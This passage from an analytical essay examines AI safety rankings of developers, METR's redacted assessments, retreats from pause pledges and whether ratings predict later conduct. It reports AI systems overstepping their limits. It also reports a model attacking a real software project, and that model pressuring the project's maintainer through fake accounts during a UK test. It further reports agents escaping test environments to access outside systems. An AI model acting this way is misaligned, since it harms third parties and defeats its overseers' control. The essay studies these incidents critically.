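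Anthropic kept the right to redact unpublished information, and in November it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second assessor might have read it differently.

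Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident, considers missing evidence a serious problem for the whole field. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. It concludes that assessors should produce and publish evidence, so that other scientists can form their own views and tell a competent assessor from an overly friendly one. Cotra accepts that trade secrets will prevent complete openness.

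Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and too close to the company, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to give up the audit.

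METR writes that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the four-company pilot and how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

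Still, METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate", which an assessor mainly concerned with pleasing the company would be unlikely to do. METR's relationship with Anthropic gives it a reason to soften its criticisms, so they are easier to trust than its reassurances. A rater could reasonably use both, but would have to rely largely on METR's word for the November findings.

### How the scores would move

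If FLI's reviewers had seen the withheld examples and lowered Anthropic by a full letter grade in both risk assessment and existential safety, its overall score would have fallen by a third of a point, from 2.66 to about 2.33. That would still have been just above OpenAI's 2.28, even if the reviewers had found nothing new about OpenAI.

OpenAI's second place is less secure. The same two cuts applied to OpenAI alone would lower its score from 2.28 to about 1.95, below Google DeepMind's 2.01. But reviewers who learned that much about OpenAI might well learn something comparable about Google DeepMind, and METR's joint report doesn't indicate which company's score would fall more.

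SaferAI's scores would not change unless Anthropic rewrote its framework. Anthropic's Transparency Index score could even rise if the company published the withheld examples, because disclosure earns points in the index.

Better evidence could therefore make the raters disagree more. It would help settle disagreements about evidence, such as whether Anthropic has a working monitor, but new facts about conduct would widen the gap between a rater that counts them and one that excludes them.

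### The best-examined company

Assessors can find faults from the inside only at companies that let them in, and those companies are also the most likely to have a long public list of faults. Suppose a company called Alder has 10 serious faults. It invites assessors, who find 8 and are allowed to publish 6. Another company, Birch, has 20 faults but admits no assessors. Its own staff find 4 and publish 1. The public record shows 6 faults at Alder and 1 at Birch, although Birch has twice as many.

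A rater could correct for this only by knowing what share of its faults each company finds and what share of those it publishes. Nobody outside the company knows the first share. METR's redaction statements give a rough idea of the second, but only for companies METR examines.

Anthropic is the closest real case to Alder. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company found the last of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. By contrast, OpenAI seems to have known about one incident involving its agents for many months before the public did, according to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026).

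Anthropic's August risk report disclosed further faults. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in its automated filtering for chemical and biological risks. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz highlights an occasion when unrestricted agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and credits the company with disclosing alarming facts it could have withheld.

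These are real faults, and a rater should count them. Comparison with xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek is difficult because the public knows far less about how those companies use AI internally. FLI's reviewers can credit an honest disclosure under the new indicator on safety incidents, but they can't deduct anything for an incident that a company never found or never mentioned.

METR tentatively plans another assessment of several companies in late 2026. It could help raters a great deal by asking every participant the same questions and publishing the answers by name. It could also list the companies that declined or withdrew. These terms might deter some companies, which is presumably why METR let participants withdraw silently.

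## Whether a ranking predicts later conduct

Someone who picks an AI supplier because it ranks first mostly cares how the company will behave, but the ranking describes what it has already done. Even a ranking that describes past conduct accurately can be a poor guide to later conduct. A rating has predictive validity if it forecasts later outcomes that are measured independently of it. *The Retrospective and Predictive Effectiveness of ESG Ratings* (2025), a study of Chinese companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores, separates this from how well a rating captures a company's past conduct.

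No one seems to have formally tested whether the AI safety rankings predict developers' later conduct. Researchers have run such tests on older corporate ratings, though, and a rough version is possible for AI.

### What a fair test needs

Anyone testing whether a ranking predicts later conduct has to name the outcomes in advance. In 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development, and it also gave up a military contract because it objected to the terms. Someone who chooses the outcomes afterwards can count whichever of these supports the conclusion they already hold.

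The outcomes also need dates. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) stopped collecting evidence for its December 2025 index on 8 November, so only later conduct can test that edition. This rule is hard to apply, because a harm may come long after the decision that contributed to it. In 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to FLI's July 2026 edition, twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations and recommended telling the police, but OpenAI only banned the account, eight months before the attack. That edition's evidence ends on 3 June, so the ban came no later than early October 2025. The attack therefore came after the December ranking, but OpenAI had decided not to call the police before the ranking was published. The reviewers lacked evidence of a past decision, rather than failing to predict a future one.

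Finally, the test has to allow for how widely people use each company's models and how much of the resulting harm becomes public. Roughly,

$$R = U \times h \times s$$

where *R* is the number of recorded incidents, *U* the amount of use, *h* the rate of harm per use, and *s* the share of harms that the public learns about. A safety ranking should track *h*, but outsiders see *R*. Suppose one company has 100 times as much use as its rival, causes harm half as often per use, and has twice as large a share of its harms made public. It will have 100 × 0.5 × 2 = 100 times as many recorded incidents, although its products are safer to use.

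MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a possible source for *R*. The tracker uses language models to sort reported incidents by type and severity, and MIT warns that these models sometimes invent details or assign severity ratings that cluster together. A tester would still need figures for *U* and *s* from other sources, and companies have little reason to help estimate *s*.

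### Predicting the next edition

The next edition of the same ranking is an easier outcome to measure. The table compares FLI's December 2025 and July 2026 editions, with scores in brackets. It omits Mistral, which first appeared in July.

| Company | December rank | July rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (2.67) | 1 (2.66) | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 (2.31) | 2 (2.28) | 0 | 0 |
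| Google DeepMind | 3 (2.08) | 3 (2.01) | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 4 (1.17) | 7 (0.65) | -3 | 9 |
| Z.ai | 5 (1.12) | 5 (0.88) | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 6 (1.10) | 4 (1.32) | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 7 (1.02) | 8 (0.47) | -1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 8 (0.98) | 6 (0.87) | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so for all eight companies

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 18}{8 \times 63} \approx 0.79$$

and for the lower five alone

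$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 18}{5 \times 24} = 0.10$$

A random ordering of eight companies would match this well only about 1% of the time. Among the lower five, nearly half of random orderings would do at least as well. The December edition correctly predicted which company would come out ahead in five of the ten pairs of those five companies, the average for coin flips.

In December, only 0.19 points separated xAI in fourth place from Alibaba in eighth. By July, the scores of the five companies in those places had changed by an average of 0.33 points, while those of the top three had changed by an average of 0.04. The December edition therefore predicted which companies would be in the top tier in July, but not the order of the companies below it.

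The lower group is sometimes more stable. Between July and December 2025, the only change in order among the seven companies in both FLI editions was that Z.ai passed Meta (ρ = 0.96). AI Lab Watch's July 2025 scores predicted FLI's July 2026 order of their six shared companies as well as FLI's own July 2025 scores did (ρ = 0.94 for both). AI Lab Watch already had Meta ahead of xAI, though by only two percentage points.

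In December, the Future of Life Institute wrote that recent steps by some of the lower-ranked companies could help close the gap with the leaders, citing Meta's new safety framework and Z.ai's work on a plan for existential risk. Meta later improved, but Z.ai got another F for existential safety. The average score of the lower five companies fell from 1.08 to 0.84 while the top three's average hardly changed, so the gap grew.

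Even identical rankings from one edition to the next would be weak evidence that a ranking predicts later conduct. FLI kept all but two of its indicators the same, and six of July's seven reviewers had also graded the companies in December. Either consistent conduct or consistent reviewer opinions could explain why the leaders kept their places.

### Eight companies after December 2025

A better test is to compare the ranking with what the companies did. The table lists conduct and events that became public after the December ranking, although some of the underlying decisions were made before it.

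| Company, in December's order | Against it | In its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dropped its pause pledge; a model attacked a real software project during a test | Published its whistleblowing policy; refused the Pentagon's terms |
| OpenAI | Weakened its pause pledge; faced a criminal investigation over a shooting | Published an account of its internal monitor |
| Google DeepMind | Weakened its pause pledge; faced a suit over a Gemini user's death | Extended its safety framework to more risks |
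| xAI | Grok produced sexualised images of children; stopped answering FLI's survey | Published safety results for Grok 4.20 |
| Z.ai | Commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release | Helped to write risk guidance for open-weight developers |
| Meta | Weakened its pause pledge; a jury ordered it to pay $375 million | Ran more safety tests; began answering FLI's survey |
| DeepSeek | Nothing clearly new in FLI's record | Paid for an outside risk assessment of V4 Pro |
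| Alibaba | An AI agent acted without permission | Dealt with that incident properly, in the reviewers' view |

The December ranking would be hard to reconstruct from the last two columns alone. xAI's entry looks the worst, but xAI ranked fourth. The top-ranked developers have serious entries in both columns, partly because they make more promises, have more users and publish more about themselves.

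### The pause pledges

Anthropic's earlier policy tied capability levels to required safeguards. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level and the safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this policy with version 3.0, which doesn't include that commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are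 blazing ahead".

The GovAI researchers Williams and Freund describe another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The old policy gave Anthropic a motive to deny that its models had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They also write that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, and it promises to try to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is similar. But at a later stage, the old policy would have required security strong enough to stop a state from stealing Anthropic's models, and the new policy only recommends this to the whole industry.

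People disagree about whether this broke a promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believe it did. But Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote of the old policy. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They add that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding, and that they themselves had already thought the company unlikely to pause.

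If they were right about that, the pledge was a poor predictor of Anthropic's conduct from the start, and the new policy more accurately describes what the company would do. That is a reasonable defence of the revision, but it also weakens the case for awarding points for pledges.

Other developers besides Anthropic have also backslid, according to FLI's reviewers. They say OpenAI's updated framework leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. FLI does not date these changes, so they may have come before the December 2025 ranking. The reviewers say Meta has backslid too. It replaced its framework in April 2026, so its change probably came after the ranking.

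All four companies that FLI discusses in this connection retreated from their commitments, including those ranked first and sixth in December, so a high rank clearly did not prevent a retreat. These cases do not show that high-ranked companies are more likely to break their word, because DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have never published a framework with a pledge to weaken. They also cannot show whether rank made any difference without a company that made a similar pledge and kept it.

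FLI's scores barely reflected the retreat. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade in the safety frameworks domain rose from a C+ to a B-. Meta's rose from a D+ to a C-, OpenAI's stayed at a C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from a C+ to a C. Anthropic's overall score went from 2.67 to 2.66. The reviewers had reasons, such as the company's new provisions for outside review, but a customer who followed only the scores would not have learned that the best-known promise in the industry was gone.

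The top score in SaferAI's ranking in March was for a policy that Anthropic had already replaced, and the company had revised the replacement three times by 26 May. A policy's score can predict conduct only while the policy is in force, and companies can revise their policies faster than raters can score them.

### Lawsuits and verdicts

The Future of Life Institute lists several lawsuits over deaths. A Texas couple alleges that ChatGPT told their 19-year-old son that a fatal combination of drugs was safe. OpenAI responded that it had since replaced the version of ChatGPT involved. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide after OpenAI deliberately removed safety protocols. Google faced five suits over chatbots made by Character.AI, a separate company founded by former Google employees, and the parties settled them in 2026. In March 2026 a father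 sued Google over the suicide of his son, who had used its Gemini chatbot. Google replied that Gemini had identified itself as AI and referred the son to a crisis hotline many times.

These are allegations, and they are a poor test of whether a ranking predicts later conduct. Several of the deaths occurred before December 2025, and a simple count of lawsuits would penalise OpenAI and Google for having more users than most of their rivals.

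The New Mexico jury's $375 million verdict against Meta is stronger evidence than an allegation, but most of the conduct behind it probably also predates the ranking. Even so, Meta's grade for current harms fell from a D+ in December to a D- in July.

The reviewers' written advice was more useful here than the ranks because it showed readers which kind of trouble to expect at each company. In December the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among users, and to be less adversarial towards alleged victims. It gave Google DeepMind similar advice about psychological harm and suggested that the company distance itself from Character.AI. This advice didn't require remarkable foresight, since earlier lawsuits had already exposed these dangers.

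### xAI as a successful prediction

The strongest evidence that rankings predict later conduct comes from xAI. In December it was the only company with an F for current harms. Researchers cited by FLI estimate that the following month Grok produced three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 depicting children.

This was a successful prediction for the domain grade but not for the overall ranking, in which xAI led the lower group and Alibaba came last. xAI fell to seventh only in July, after the images had appeared. That rank came too late to support a claim that a low ranking predicted the worst record on current harms.

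One successful prediction among eight companies could be luck, but this one had a plausible basis because the problem with Grok was already public in May 2025. A grade for a harm that has already begun may be a better predictor of further harm of the same kind than an average across six domains.

### The Pentagon, a British test and the European Commission

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is among the strongest evidence in any company's favour, because the company lost a contract over it, a much greater sacrifice than publishing a policy. The refusal is consistent with Anthropic's first place in the December ranking, but the ranking can hardly be credited with predicting it, because FLI had no indicator for military work until July, and a company can refuse such terms only if a military customer proposes them.

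Anthropic also kept a smaller promise. It told FLI in 2025 that it would soon publish its whistleblowing policy, and by July 2026 it had done so.

Two other developments came after the evidence used in both editions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no harm resulted. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate when the institute replayed the scenario, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

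On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within the month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Opening an investigation would not mean the Commission had found a violation, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this sort of testing.

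Both developments came to light through outside testing or the companies' own disclosures, so *s* is unusually high for these two companies. This makes the developments weaker evidence against the ranking than they first appear, even though they involve the companies in first and second place. The British test is still worrying evidence about how well Anthropic trains its models to behave, and the company's first-place ranking did not predict the result.

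### When incidents feed the next grade

FLI's new indicator for safety incidents makes the index more informative about the past, but it can also make the index seem to predict incidents it has already counted. For example, xAI's place in the July ranking would match its incidents in 2026, but only because Grok's images had counted toward its F for current harms.

How much incidents affect a company's overall score depends on the reviewers. If the nine indicators for current harms had equal weight, moving from the best mark to the worst on incidents would lower the overall score by about 0.08 points. If every reviewer let a single severe incident decide the whole current harms domain, the loss could be as much as 0.72 points.

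The same problem will arise with FLI's next edition if it covers the British test and the European investigations. Those events can test the July 2026 ranking but not a later one that takes them into account, so a fall in Anthropic's next score would not separately confirm that something had gone wrong.

### What older corporate ratings predicted

*How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) addressed these problems in a study of environmental ratings. It covered 588 American companies that the agency KLD rated between 1991 and 2003, for a total of 3,831 yearly observations. KLD recorded up to seven environmental "strengths" for each company, such as recycling, and up to seven "concerns", such as substantial emissions.

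The outcomes came mainly from government records of toxic emissions, fines and major spills, so they did not depend on KLD's opinion. The researchers generally compared a rating with outcomes two years later. In simplified form, their model was

$$\text{Harm}_{t} = F(\beta_1 \text{Rating}_{t-2} + \beta_2 X_{t-2} + \beta_3 \text{Harm}_{t-2})$$

where *X* stands for the company's size and industry and the year. They ran it first without the last term and then with it. The second version is the harder test, because a rating can seem to predict pollution simply by noting which companies already pollute. The table gives the results for a company with one more concern than an otherwise similar company.

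| Outcome | Without past harm in the model | With past harm in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | Nearly three times as high | 33% higher |
| Value of fines | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Fines per year (average 1.06) | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Chance of a major spill (average 14.0%) | 16.6% | 16.1% |

Concerns therefore added some information beyond a company's past record. Strengths had no large or statistically significant relationship with any of the outcomes. KLD flagged only 53% of the companies with the highest emissions relative to sales.

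The evidence on AI companies shows a similar split between concerns and strengths. xAI's F for harm was followed by more harm, but companies did not always keep the written commitments they had received credit for. SaferAI's ranking consists almost entirely of what KLD would have called strengths. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation, which would weaken any link between a score and later conduct.

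The comparison is limited because pollution recurs from year to year and companies must report it to a regulator. No company has lost control of a superintelligent system, so raters have no record of such failures from which to extrapolate. The KLD study is most relevant to recurring harms such as unsafe chatbots, and much less relevant to the catastrophes that worry FLI and SaferAI.

Serafeim and Yoon (2022), in *Stock price reactions to ESG news*, found that the average of several raters' scores predicted how favourable later news about a company would be, but less well for companies on which the raters disagreed. According to a summary by Mirova, an asset manager, the raters were MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters, and the sample covered thousands of companies. If AI rankings work the same way, the raters' shared rating of Anthropic deserves more trust than any one rater's rating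 of Meta or DeepSeek.

*The Retrospective and Predictive Effectiveness of ESG Ratings* tested two Chinese agencies' scores for companies in a leading stock index from 2016 to 2020. It compared the scores with measures of negative events, including the number of court cases against a company and the sums involved. The scores reflected past events but only partly predicted future ones.

*Do ESG Ratings and Violation Records Complement or Substitute Each Other?*, a study of American companies, found that those with good ratings later had fewer negative news events, while those with past violations had more. It also found that each measure added information the other lacked. A cautious buyer of AI services might likewise consider both a company's incident record and its rank.

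*Must social performance ratings be idiosyncratic?* proposes using machine learning to weight each indicator by how much it helps predict later controversies. This would replace judgments such as FLI's decision to count its six domains equally. But the AI rankings contain far too little data for this method. FLI's last three editions contain 24 company scores in total, while the latest edition alone uses 37 indicators, so a model could fit past controversies perfectly and still fail to predict future ones.

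### Ratings that change what companies do

A rating can also influence the conduct it is supposed to predict. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Tegmark told Axios that FLI's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at AI developers, and took the rising number of replies as a sign that the companies care.

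A favourable rating can also make later conduct worse. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study of KLD's first ratings in the early 1990s, which found that a favourable rating led companies to reduce their later performance. If a leading AI developer responded in the same way, its high rank would predict its later conduct poorly, partly because the rank itself had influenced that conduct.

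FLI's recommendations offer a small test of its influence. In December it asked Meta to complete the survey, and Meta did. It also asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make the thresholds in their safety frameworks measurable, which would constrain them much more than completing a survey, and it had to ask all three again in July.
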